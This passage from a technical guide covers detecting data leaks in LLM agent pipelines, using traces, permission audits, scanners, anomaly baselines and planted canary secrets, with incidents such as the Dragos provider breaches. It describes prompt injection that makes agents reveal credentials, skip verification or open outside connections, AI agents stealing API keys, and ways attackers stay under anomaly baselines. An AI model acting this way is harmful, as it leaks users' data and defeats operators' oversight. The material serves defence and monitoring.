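   OR (owner <> customer AND owner <> 'shared');
```

For Ms Adler's trace, the query returns only D3, the damage assessor's report. The first two conditions are needed because SQL treats a comparison with a missing value as neither true nor false, and leaves the row out. Without them, a retriever that stopped recording owners would appear to have no faults.

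The owner in this table should come from the insurer's policy register. If it came from the search index, the query could miss labelling mistakes. For example, if a clerk had filed D3 under Ms Adler's number, a working filter would let the document through, and the query would show no mismatch because it would use the same wrong label.

The insurer can use the other rows in the result to find the cause. If D3 is the only document that appears for the wrong customers, its entry in the index is probably wrong. If many customers received other people's documents, and all the cases date from one configuration version onwards, a release probably removed the filter. Cases that follow shortly after a request by the document's owner suggest that a cache is the cause. The insurer then reads the request that its retriever sends to the index. If that request does not filter by customer, the insurer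 has found the fault. It can check the repair by searching from one test account for a document that belongs to another.

An unfiltered retriever returns another person's document only when that document resembles the question closely enough. If this happens in one retrieval in a thousand, the query would miss the fault on about 74% of days with 300 retrievals. If the insurer records the filter as an attribute on every retrieval span, a search for spans without one would find the fault on the first request, whatever documents came back.

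The insurer's own staff are allowed to read many customers' files, so checking who owns a document isn't enough for them. A query over staff requests has to compare each document with the files the employee is allowed to open, or it will flag nearly every request.

### Permissions granted and permissions used

For tool credentials, let G be the set of permissions that the operator granted and U the set that the traces show in use over some period. The unused permissions are

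G \ U

which means everything in G that is not in U. The reverse, U \ G, should be empty. If it isn't, the list of grants is incomplete, or the tool acted with a credential that nobody listed.

Suppose the insurer's tools share one service account, and the traces for the past 90 days give these invented figures:

| Permission | Uses in 90 days | What the insurer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Read any claim | 41,200 | Limit it to the current customer's claims |
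| Email the customer | 9,600 | Keep it |
| Email any other address | 310 | Find out why the assistant uses it |
| Change the amount of a claim | 0 | Remove it |
| Suspend all payments | 0 | Keep it for emergencies, outside the everyday credential |

The subtraction returns the last two permissions. A program would treat them the same way, but the insurer created the permission to suspend payments for emergencies in which fraud or a software error sends money to the wrong people. If such emergencies occur at random, about once a year, the chance of seeing none in 90 days of traces is e^(−90/365), or about 78%. The chance of seeing none in a full year is still about 37%. A program that removed every unused permission would therefore probably remove this one, and the staff would find out when they needed it.

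The insurer can remove the permission from the assistant's everyday credential. A named employee could then grant it for an hour when necessary and record who asked and why. The insurer should rehearse this procedure, since it may fail in an emergency if nobody has tried it.

Subtraction also keeps some permissions that should be removed. The assistant used "email any other address" 310 times, including once to send the copy of Ms Adler's letter, so the fault itself makes the permission look necessary. The assistant also uses "read any claim" constantly, but each request needs only one customer's claims. To find these excess permissions, a reviewer has to compare both the permission names and the arguments of the calls with what each task required.

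Sampling makes the result worse. At a 1% rate, a permission that the assistant used 50 times has about a 61% chance of appearing in no stored trace. Full logs from the database or cloud provider are a better source for U, even if they contain no text.

Comparing traces with declared settings might have exposed the excessive default permissions in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. According to SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access*, researchers at Zenity Labs showed that one prompt could make an agent reveal its temporary credentials. The default permissions then let an attacker find other agents in the same account and region, inspect their source code and reach stored conversations. An agent that only answers questions doesn't need to do any of this, so these permissions would have stayed on its list of unused permissions.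 Zenity Labs told AWS in December 2025. AWS had changed how the service supplies credentials by February 2026, but the excessive permissions remained until at least September.

### When the provider's log is off

A thief who steals the insurer's key to a model provider can call the provider directly, and the pipeline's traces will contain none of these calls. If the insurer counts tokens for every request, it can compare its total with the provider's bill. If the bill shows 900 million tokens and the traces show 600 million, either a thief or an uninstrumented program used the other 300 million. The insurer needs the provider's log to find out which, and that log may be turned off.

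The security company Permiso saw this problem among its clients in 2024, when attackers used stolen AWS keys to run models on the clients' Amazon Bedrock accounts. Bedrock can record prompts and answers (invocation logging), but Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* says that none of the affected clients had turned this on, so nobody could tell what the attackers had used the models for.

Permiso then turned on logging in its own account and published one of the account's keys on GitHub. Attackers tried the key within minutes. In August 2024 one of them made more than 75,000 successful model calls in two days, nearly all for a sexual role-play service. Those two days of use cost $3,500, according to Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024). AWS had warned Permiso about the exposed key on the first day, but the restrictions it later placed on the key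 did not yet cover Bedrock. AWS told Krebs on Security that its services had worked as designed and that the researchers had deliberately ignored basic security practice.

AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* still lists invocation logging as disabled by default. The setting applies to one account in one region, so an operator that enables it in Frankfurt gets no records of calls in Ohio. It also covers only calls through the `bedrock-runtime` endpoint, so the same kinds of call through `bedrock-mantle` leave no entry. An operator can check for gaps by making a test call through every endpoint and region it uses and looking for each call in the log. The entries include the region, the model and the caller's identity, so they also help with the unexpected-region row of the table.

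Some attackers first check whether logging is on. Permiso found that, by default, a popular program for sharing stolen keys won't use an account that has logging on. @IT's *Amazon S3侵害から「わずか8分」* (2026) describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig observed in November 2025, in which the attackers confirmed that logging was off and then called nine models. Logging may therefore deter some thieves as well as record them, but the logs are another store of customers' text to protect.

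An intruder with administrator rights can also turn logging off or send the records somewhere else. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* reproduces a detection rule that raises an alert when anyone deletes or changes the logging configuration. Administrators also make such changes for good reasons, for example when moving logs to a new destination. The rule's notes advise checking that the person was expected to make the change and that the new destination belongs to the organisation.

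### An open port that nobody has used

If anyone on the internet could open the administration page of the insurer's gateway with the factory password, the pipeline's traces would not show it. The traces may not change even after an intruder logs in, because the instrumentation follows customers' requests, which don't involve the administration page.

There is now little time to find such a page. In an AWS study, according to Infobae, the median time before a newly connected decoy server received its first attack aimed at AI software fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. The fastest attack came after 87 seconds. Decoys are built to attract attackers, so an ordinary server may go longer without an attack, but a monthly review of traces would still be far too slow.

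In November 2026, CJ Moses described on Amazon's security blog what some of these attackers were doing. According to Moses, they ran AI agents on ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing security by attacking systems. Between 3 October and 5 November, the agents sent requests to Amazon decoys that imitated services giving access to language models. The requests contained records of the agents' own campaigns.

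Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes the largest of the campaigns. The agents searched the internet for exposed AI applications, took the keys stored in them, tested the keys and added the working ones to a shared pool. They then used the pooled keys to pay for the model calls needed to find more. Their records listed hundreds of targets, including gateways such as LiteLLM and One API and application builders such as Dify and FastGPT. Amazon warned that the agents had not necessarily breached every listed target.

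The agents mostly exploited familiar mistakes. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* lists default administrator passwords, unfinished installations, exposed configuration files and known software flaws. An operator can look for all of these without traces by inventorying its servers, scanning from outside its network and checking version numbers.

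Gateways attract attackers because they hold many secrets in one place. Microsoft (2026) analysed an attack on LiteLLM gateways in which the attacker's program read the settings in the gateway's memory. The program extracted keys for model providers, the gateway's master key, database connection details and passwords, and sent them to the attacker. An operator that adds a gateway to get better records must therefore protect it more carefully than most servers.

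### Checking the code and settings before release

Static analysis examines source code and settings files without running the code. Unlike tracing, it can find a dangerous setting that no request has used yet.

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a free scanner for agents written in Python. The scanner follows data through the code from a tool's inputs to dangerous operations, such as running a system command. It checks MCP servers' settings files for faults such as access to too much of the disk, missing authentication and exposed passwords. It can also connect to a running MCP server and check the tool descriptions for hidden instructions, without running any tools. It also compares the current settings with a saved copy.

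Zhang and colleagues tested the scanner on 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities. It found 40 and raised six false alerts, so its recall was about 95% and its precision about 87%. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 of the vulnerabilities and raised no false alerts. Neither found any of the MCP faults, because they don't interpret those settings files. (The paper gives Bandit's recall as 29.7%, which leaves five of the 42 vulnerabilities out of the count. With all of them it would be 26%.)

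The test is small, and Zhang and colleagues assembled it themselves. Even if the 42 vulnerabilities were a random sample of those in real agents, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 99%. The reported figure also overstates precision for configuration faults. All six false alerts came from the checks on MCP settings, where the samples contained about ten real faults, so roughly three in eight alerts about those settings were wrong.

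The scanner follows data only within one function. If the insurer's `send_email` tool passed its recipient list to a separate function that contacted the mail server, the scanner would lose track of the list. It also runs only a simple pattern search on JavaScript and TypeScript, and both of the vulnerabilities it missed were in a sample of TypeScript and ordinary text. A missing customer filter is difficult for any general scanner to detect, because a search without a filter is normal code and only the insurer knows that its retriever should never run one.

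Shukla, Bellov and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening*, go further and try to repair what they find. They define a leakage path as a sequence

⟨s, v₁, …, v_k, σ⟩

where s is a sensitive source, σ is a sink, and each v is a step that the data passes through on the way. A program first reads the source code and lists the agents, their tools and their uses of memory. A language model then labels the data at each step, for example as personal data or credentials, and ranks the paths by risk. Everything downstream of a sensitive source inherits its label, as in the strict form of taint tracking, so some of the reported paths will never leak anything.

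Shukla and colleagues deal with this by running the application. A second component rewrites the prompts and restricts the tools along the riskiest paths, and then a third tries to make the application leak data. It inspects tool arguments, tool results, outgoing requests and final answers, much the same data as a full-text trace contains. Each attack runs several times and counts as successful if any run leaks. The third component also gives the application ordinary tasks to check that the repairs have not broken it. If an attack succeeds or an ordinary task fails, the application goes back for more changes, for up to ten rounds.

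An operator with stored traces can use part of this method. If static analysis finds a path from the claims database to an outside weather service, the insurer can search its traces for requests that called both tools and check what the weather service received. Any claim details there would confirm the path, but their absence wouldn't rule it out, because customers may not yet have asked a question that leads the agent to follow it.

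Shukla and colleagues tested the system on five applications, three of which they had built themselves. One was an assistant for monitoring a mobile network. Its agent's settings contained a database password that ordinary-looking questions might reveal. Across the five applications, leaks fell by 100% under simple jailbreaks and attempts to override the instructions, and by 91% when the attacker claimed that the situation was urgent or dangerous. The applications had already been through repair rounds with the same kinds of attack, so the results may look better than they would against an unfamiliar one. An operator using the method could reserve one kind of attack for the final test.

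## Detecting unusual patterns across many traces

A reviewer can compare thousands of traces to find behaviour that is unusual for the pipeline. This can reveal faults that a settings query would miss because nobody thought to describe them.

### What many traces show together

Some leaks look harmless when each trace is reviewed alone. A reviewer who sees the insurer's assistant copy one customer's letter to a repair firm may take it for a courtesy. But if a count by recipient shows that the same outside address received letters about 140 customers, somebody should find out who owns the address. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who spreads an attack over many agents, with about two attempts per agent. No single agent's violation count stands out, but the combined records show attempts close together in time and from the same network addresses.

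Comparing traces over time can show that a release changed the pipeline's behaviour, and comparing them between users can show that one user behaves unlike the rest. For example, an employee who normally opens a dozen claims a day through the assistant might open 400 on a Sunday, with each retrieval within that employee's permissions.

### From traces to a short list of alerts

The reviewer first chooses the unit to compare, such as a request or a user, because a leak that is obvious in one unit can be invisible in another. For example, a single request containing ten customers' files looks strange, but if a user spreads those files across ten requests, each one looks normal until the reviewer groups the requests by user.

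| Unit | Feature to compute | Possible cause of an unusual value |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Order of tool calls; documents read | An injected instruction, or a missing filter |
| Session | Volume of text sent out | Someone extracting data a little at a time |
| User | Number of customers whose files were opened | A stolen account or a curious employee |
| Tool | Domains of the recipients | A changed setting |

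Features that ignore the text may not be enough to detect attacks. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained classifiers to tell attacked sessions from normal ones and measured them by AUROC, the chance that a random attacked session scores higher than a random normal one (0.5 for guessing). With tool names, response lengths and a hash of the arguments, a neural network reached 0.64. With the text of the arguments and responses, it reached 0.92, and a simpler method based on decision trees reached 0.975. All the attacked sessions came from one model and the normal ones from eight, so the classifiers may partly have learned that model's style. The metadata also left out recipient domains and document owners, which an operator can record without keeping the text, so a classifier using richer metadata might score higher than 0.64.

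Zavrak also found that the metadata score rose from 0.64 to 0.90 when sessions from the same task appeared in both the training and the test data, because the classifier had learned which tools belonged to which task. To avoid this inflated score, an operator testing a detector should put all the traces of a task in either the training data or the test data.

The next step is to build a baseline, a description of normal values to compare new traces with. For a volume, a common score is (x − μ)/σ, where x is the new trace's value, μ is the baseline's mean and σ is its standard deviation. If requests send out 2,000 characters on average, with a standard deviation of 500, a request that sends 6,000 scores 8. For recipient domains, the score can be whether the domain is new.

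Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, build their baseline only from runs known to have succeeded, and set the alert limit by choosing what share of those runs the monitor may flag. They study agents that quietly leave a task unfinished, but the method also applies to leaks. Their main setting is 10%, which would produce 500 false alerts a day on 5,000 good requests. An operator who can check only five false alerts a day needs a limit of 0.1%. Setting that limit reliably takes thousands of trusted traces, and their main test had 64.

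Finally, the operator groups the alerts that concern the same user, tool or document, so that several weak signs can add up. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, keeps a risk r for each person, device or service and updates it with every new signal of weight w:

r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Two signals of weight 0.5 give a risk of 0.75, which is above the alert limit of 0.7. Signals get less weight if they come from rules that fire often, and the risk halves every six hours if nothing new happens.

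Canale tested this on a simulated cloud company with 415,040 logged events a day, and judged each method by the share of attacks it found before raising ten false alerts a day. Behaviour baselines alone found 7%. Combining signals for each person, device or service found 49%, and tuning the rules and passing risk between linked people, devices and services raised that to 71%. Part of the gain came from adding ordinary detection rules to the baselines. The simulation also logs everything perfectly. On a set of real login records, the same methods found the attackers' activity within the alert limit only once.

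Giving the grouped alerts to a language model would shorten the list further. In Canale's tests, models removed 90% of the false alerts they saw, but they also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks.

### Comparing traces before and after a prompt change

Suppose the insurer changes its assistant's instructions. In 5,000 traces from before the change, 20 contain an email to an external recipient, meaning anyone other than the customer or the insurer's staff. In 5,000 traces from after it, 150 do. The two proportions are p₁ = 0.004 and p₂ = 0.03, and the proportion in both periods together is p = 170/10,000 = 0.017. The two-proportion test divides the difference by the amount of variation that chance would normally produce:

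z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

z = 0.026 / √(0.017 × 0.983 × 0.0004) ≈ 10.1

If nothing had changed, z would fall outside ±2 about 5% of the time and would practically never reach ±10. The rise is plausibly between 2.1 and 3.1 percentage points.

The test assumes that the traces are independent. If they came in groups of ten near-identical requests, for instance from brokers who each submit a batch of claims, the insurer would effectively have 500 observations from each period, and z would fall to about 3.2, which would still indicate a clear change. A reviewer who runs the test on 200 features every day should expect about nine z values beyond ±2 each day by chance alone, and so needs a higher threshold.

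So the assistant now writes to outsiders more often, but z doesn't show whether those emails are appropriate. The 20 earlier emails could all have been leaks, while all 130 additional ones could be proper, since the new instructions may tell the assistant to copy in a customer's lawyer when the customer has asked for this. To find out, someone has to compare the recipients with what each customer agreed to.

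The test also doesn't show that the new prompt caused the change. A storm in the same week would bring more repair firms into the correspondence. The insurer may have started recording the "copy to" field on the same day, or begun keeping every trace with an outside recipient while sampling the rest. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, warns that records with a uniform structure do not necessarily have the same meaning. A baseline that spans two versions of the instrumentation can fail for this reason. A better test is to run both prompts for a week and assign requests to them at random, so that the storm and the logging affect both groups equally.

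Some systems use language models to look for unusual patterns. In *Insights Generator* (2026), an agent that investigates a suspected pattern must quote at least eight traces as evidence and may not generalise from a comparison of fewer than 20. Requiring quotations is also useful for human reviewers, because reading a few of the 150 emails may explain the rise faster than another statistic.

### TraceAegis

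A baseline can also describe how an agent normally carries out a task. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) learns such a baseline from the tool calls in normal traces. It needs only each tool's input, output and position in the call sequence, all of which a gateway can record.

TraceAegis gives the example of a clinic's agent that reads a patient's symptoms, recommends departments and fetches a checklist from each. A patient with two complaints may need two departments, and the agent can contact them in either order. A list of permitted sequences would have to include every combination of departments in every order, so TraceAegis breaks the traces into smaller pieces.

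TraceAegis first gives each tool a level, starting from the earliest position at which the tool appears in any normal trace, and adjusts the levels until they fit all the traces. Here the tool that lists symptoms is on level 1, the one that recommends departments is on level 2, and the departments are on level 3. TraceAegis then splits each trace into execution units, which take one tool from each level. A visit to two departments becomes two units, one for each.

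A language model then writes a rule for each unit, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics", and merges rules that involve the same tools, for example into "knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

TraceAegis checks a new trace for two kinds of anomaly:

- A structural anomaly is a unit that never occurred in the normal traces, such as a call to a department before anyone has looked up the symptoms.
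- A semantic anomaly is a familiar unit in the wrong circumstances, such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark from the clinic agent and a second agent that handles a car manufacturer's purchase requests. For each agent it has 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones, half of each kind. They compared TraceAegis with the underlying language model working alone. The reported scores fit a test on 300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each agent, which gives these counts for the two best models:

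| Agent and model | Abnormal traces found, model alone | Abnormal traces found, TraceAegis | Normal traces flagged, model alone | Normal traces flagged, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 233 | 291 | 6 | 23 |
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 233 | 289 | 15 | 10 |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 147 | 280 | 7 | 18 |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 227 | 280 | 12 | 21 |

TraceAegis found many more of the abnormal traces, but in three of the four rows it flagged more normal ones too. With DeepSeek-V3, it flagged 3.3% of normal clinic traces and 7% of normal purchasing traces. At 5,000 normal requests a day, that would be roughly 170 false alerts for the clinic or 350 for purchasing. There would be far fewer real alerts if anomalies are as rare as leaks usually are.

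Splitting traces into units mattered more than the rules. With GPT-OSS-120B, removing the splitting step lowered the F1 score on the clinic traces from 0.948 to 0.499, while removing the rules lowered it to 0.892.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find vulnerabilities in code. The company's red team, which tests its systems by attacking them, hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent would fetch. In some runs, the agent then wrote its report before verifying its findings. In others, it executed a script that opened an outside connection instead of following a link to code as it normally would. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such runs. The paper reports this as 94.3% accuracy, but it is recall because it counts only attacks. Without a count of false alerts on the company's normal traces, we can't tell how much work the system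 would have created for staff.

The method suits agents with a fixed workflow, like these three, but a general office assistant may produce new units every day. Also, most of the benchmark's anomalies are not leaks. In the semantic anomalies, which make up half, the agent chooses the wrong department or company division.

The comparison step could easily miss the copied email in Ms Adler's trace. Its tool calls come in the usual order, so the trace would pass the structural check. The semantic check uses a language model instructed to match two sets of conditions if at least one pair of items is similar, and to accept extra items. Ms Adler's own address would match the rule for `send_email`, and the second address would probably count as an acceptable extra. An operator looking for leaks would have to reverse the instruction about extra items, because a leak often consists of just such an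 item.

### A detector in daily use at Uber

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber uses to monitor its employees' AI agents and that relies less on past behaviour. It covers more than 7,200 computers and over 10,000 agent sessions a day. One language model screens every session and passes anything doubtful to a second, which investigates and can read a tool's source code and the company's policies. In ten months, the system found hundreds of credentials that employees or their agents had accidentally shared outside the company.

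On a benchmark that Li and colleagues built from Uber's records, the system detected 67% of 42 attacks and raised no false alerts on 260 harmless tasks. With a sample of that size, the true false-alert rate could still be as high as about 1.1%, or 110 alerts a day at Uber's volume. On AgentDojo, the system detected every attack and raised three false alerts in 93 tasks. Li and colleagues accepted missed attacks to keep false alerts low, which is reasonable when each alert starts an expensive investigation.

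### Where baselines go wrong

Legitimate work varies, so a single baseline for all of it will flag people doing unusual but proper jobs. Narrower baselines help. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, failed runs were longer than successful ones for an airline's agent but slightly shorter for a shop's, so a single length limit would have worked only for the airline's. In Canale's simulation, large data thefts went undetected until each user had a separate baseline for each database table and hour, which caught 29 of 39 thefts.

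Narrow groups contain little data, though. If 40 traces of some rare task include no outside recipient, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. For such groups, the insurer can rank the traces by score and have someone read the top ten each day, instead of setting a limit it has no data to justify.

A leak that was there from the start is harder to deal with. If the retriever has returned other customers' documents since its first day, that is normal behaviour, and comparing any two months will show no change. Naagarajan and Streif propose learning only from trusted runs, but this works here only if someone has checked those runs for leaks. They count a run as trusted if it completes the task, and Ms Adler's request passes that test. Before using a baseline, the insurer should therefore have people approve the outside recipients in it, as for any undocumented setting, and run the ownership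 query, which works however common the fault is. In TraceAegis, new traces can add relations between tools but cannot remove them, so an operator who finds a leak in the baseline has to delete the affected traces and relearn the baseline.

An attacker who knows roughly what normal traces look like can keep an attack within the normal range. Zavrak's neural network detected 82% of attacks that changed only a tool's response, but only 37% of those that changed only its arguments, such as by swapping one file path for another. Such a change can be smaller than the ordinary difference between two requests.

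Staying within the baseline slows the attacker down. Suppose 20 of every 5,000 traces normally contain an outside recipient, and an attacker adds five more each period. Over one period, comparing 25 with 20 gives a z of only 0.7. Over twenty periods, comparing 500 with 400 gives 3.3. By then 100 letters have gone out, and the calculation assumes that nothing else changed, so this is a weak defence on its own. Counting by recipient detects the leak sooner if the letters all go to one address, since few outsiders have a reason to receive mail about five unrelated customers. If the attacker uses a different address each time, no single recipient will stand out, so the insurer needs a rule about who may receive letters.

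### How to read a vendor's anomaly rate

Codenotary announced in a June 2026 press release that AgentMon, a monitoring product it sells, was tracking more than 3 million AI-agent interactions a day and that about 7% of them, or 210,000, had triggered an anomaly detection. The detections cover security, compliance and operations, so they can include an agent that retries a failed call too often as well as one that exposes a password.

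The release does not define an interaction. If it is a single tool call, and a session contains 15 calls that each have an independent 7% chance of an alert, about two thirds of all sessions would contain at least one alert. If it is a whole session, only 7% of sessions would. One agent stuck in a loop could also produce thousands of the 210,000. The mix of customers may change quickly too, since Salivio (2026), in *Codenotary launches AgentMon 3 for AI agent security*, reported that by July the company was claiming more than 5 million interactions a day.

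The share of traces flagged as unusual depends on the detector as much as on the traffic. In *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran three detectors on the same 2,646 agent traces, 14.8% of which were labelled anomalous. The detectors flagged 18%, 42% and 50% of the traces. Each found 81% of the labelled anomalies, so the differences in flag rate came entirely from false alerts. An operator who saw only the flag rates might have attributed the differences to the traffic.

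To make the 7% meaningful, Codenotary would have to publish how it defines an interaction, how many alerts of each type remain after removing repeats, and what share of them people confirmed as real. Reviewing 400 randomly chosen alerts would be enough to estimate the confirmed share to within about five percentage points. Estimating how many leaks the product misses would take a second sample, from the 93% of interactions it did not flag.

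## Planting traceable secrets to see where data goes after it leaves

In Ms Adler's trace, S3 begins when the assistant sends its prompt to the router and ends 1.5 seconds later, when the model's reply arrives. In between, the router picked an inference provider, which may have passed the prompt to another company. Each of them had to decrypt the prompt to process it, and any spans they recorded went to their own trace stores. The insurer's trace therefore ends at the router's interface, and S3 would look the same if someone beyond that point had copied the whole prompt.

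An operator can plant a canary, a unique fake secret or link that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. If someone uses it, the text that contained it has probably leaked. This works without the provider's help, even if the provider doesn't know it has a problem.

### Linking a canary to one request and one route

The operator creates a new canary for each test request, never uses it anywhere else, and records the request's time, route and privacy settings. If someone tries the canary three weeks later, the operator can look up the request that carried it. Each canary needs a long random string. If the planted links ended in 1, 2 and 3, a visitor who saw the first could guess the others, and the operator would blame routes that had not leaked.

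| Canary | What sets it off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the operator's server | A person or program opens it | Security scanners and link previews open links too |
| Host name | A program looks up its address | The lookup may reveal only an intermediate name server |
| Cloud access key | Someone signs a request with it | A thief may keep it without trying it |
| Password for a decoy server | Someone tries to log in | The thief has to find and reach the server |

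The access key has to be real, because the cloud provider would reject an invented key without telling the operator, but the account it opens is empty.

A use shows that the canary leaked somewhere on its route, which may include several companies. To narrow this down, the operator sends the same prompt by different routes, with a new canary in each copy. Suppose the insurer sends 50 prompts by each of four routes and gets these invented results:

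| Route | Canaries that someone used |
|---|---|
| Router, then provider A | 12 of 50 |
| Directly to provider A | 11 of 50 |
| Router, then provider B | 0 of 50 |
| Directly to provider B | 0 of 50 |

The leak is probably at provider A or one of its suppliers. If the direct route to A had also produced no alerts, the leak would probably have been somewhere between the router and A, such as at a reseller the router had not disclosed. The test can't distinguish provider A from its suppliers, because the insurer can reach them only through A.

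### Stolen keys at three providers

HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, led a test of this kind on widely used AI services from July to November 2026. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 19 November 2026) reports that his team planted canaries in two million prompts and found breaches at three providers, theft of prompts, and companies that ignored zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store a request or its answer after processing.

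The canaries included AWS access keys, web links, host names and links to private code repositories, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. Moore sent each secret in only one request to one provider. To find leaking resellers, he sent otherwise identical requests to the same model through different resellers and checked which routes led to a secret being used.

Dragos also tried to list the companies on each route, using two techniques described in KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. Each request contained a link to an image on Dragos's server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address and the time of the fetch. Some requests also contained small errors, and each router wrapped the error message it received in one of its own, which exposed the chain of systems behind it. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes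 this way, and several hundred of them included a system it could not identify.

The three providers with breaches did not know about them until Dragos got in touch. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest, somebody stole a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, and got every request Dragos sent in those periods.

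The thief tested some keys within hours. Later account activity included listing stored files, searching for more secrets, and trying to enable AI models and add new users to keep access. Altogether, the stolen keys produced tens of thousands of AWS calls.

Dragos observed the use of the keys directly, since it had full logging on the empty accounts. This evidence strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that someone had broken into the providers. If the keys had leaked from Dragos's own list, for example, the thief would probably also have had the keys that were sent to many other providers.

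It is less clear where in the largest provider's systems the theft happened. The thief also had keys from requests that never reached a model because the provider had turned them away. Dragos takes this to mean that the thief copied requests as they entered the provider's systems. But a thief with access to a log of rejected requests could have got the same keys, and KBY Technologies notes that nobody has confirmed the cause.

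A privacy setting that stops a provider from storing requests can't protect them from an intruder who copies them on arrival, before the provider decides whether to store them. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag. That doesn't prove that those providers broke their promise not to store them, because an intruder can read a request while the provider is still processing it.

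Dragos also concluded that one attacker had probably broken into two of the providers, because someone used keys from both together, almost immediately, from a single rented server. Someone who bought keys from two different thieves would have left a similar record, but the speed makes this less likely. On 1 November the same attacker used ARTEX, an open-source attack framework, to check that keys still worked. CJ Moses described ARTEX in Amazon's decoy traffic too, but because anyone can use it, its presence in both campaigns isn't enough to connect them.

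Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' requests too. Dragos could not observe this because it had planted canaries only in its own prompts. But the providers handled the test prompts alongside everyone else's, and a thief who took every test request during those periods probably wasn't choosing which requests to copy.

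### Resellers and links opened weeks later

In the remaining findings, some sellers on an open marketplace for model access collected prompts without a break-in, by offering the lowest price and switching on ordinary request logging. Several people on what looked like home internet connections then opened the planted links or guessed at login pages. One of them, on a Mac in France, tried to log in to Dragos's server as its administrator by typing in the passwords from two prompts by hand.

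Dragos also found a router that sent some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers. A seller on the marketplace could therefore have read prompts from a customer who had avoided it. The router's operator said that it had stopped sending traffic there.

The third group of findings concerns an AI developer in China that Dragos did not name. From July to October, the developer's systems fetched the planted links in over half of the prompts its models received. The share was about two thirds for requests marked as ZDR or "no data collection", so the flags did not prevent the fetching. Prompts sent to US companies that resell the developer's models led to fetches by the same systems, so at least the links had reached those systems.

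A service may open the links in a request while it prepares an answer or checks for abuse, so a fetch alone does not prove that anyone stored the prompt. Timing helps distinguish the two. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that someone or something opened test links several days after Dragos sent them, despite the ZDR setting.

One case is particularly hard to explain without storage. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a link, somebody posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it got the rest from another record. KBY Technologies concludes that the record was a stored copy of the full prompt, although a stored copy of the link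 would have been enough.

These figures don't measure the share of all AI traffic that leaks. The largest theft took a couple of hundred keys, about one per 10,000 test prompts, but the theft rate at that provider during those periods was 100%. A customer's risk depends mostly on which provider received the request and when.

### OpenRouter's response and three kinds of fault

Three days after Moore's report, the router company OpenRouter responded with *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), dated 22 November. It announced that it had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It also stopped treating 125 endpoints as eligible for ZDR (an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model). Some of these lost eligibility only as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of endpoints that leaked. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of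 its own systems.

The company is now adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continually. An endpoint that lost its ZDR status has to pass validation to get it back.

Press accounts disagree about which providers OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* both name Together AI, Phala and Novita, and both drew on the same article by the news site BleepingComputer. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that these three companies published disclosures, but that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named the removed providers.

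The second version is better supported. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, OpenRouter had still not named the three providers as of 1 December. Its announcement mentions the removals and separately links to a list of providers' security notices, and some journalists probably assumed that the listed providers were the ones removed. It is also not known whether the three removed providers are the three where Dragos found breaches.

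The disclosures are still useful because they describe three different faults. ENTER.CO gives these details:

| Company | What it disclosed | Period | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a repository credential on GitHub, and an outsider used the access to download samples of stored prompts | Prompts from June and July | Stolen credential |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that handled OpenRouter requests for one DeepSeek model | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November | Compromised server |
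| Novita | A wrong setting sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service | 28 May to 11 November | Routing error |

A ZDR promise would have helped at Together AI if the company had applied it to those requests, because the outsider could not have downloaded prompts that were not stored. It would have helped much less at Phala, where the attacker controlled a server that was processing requests. The attacker also took application credentials from Phala's machines, so Phala would have had to replace those credentials as well as remove the attacker.

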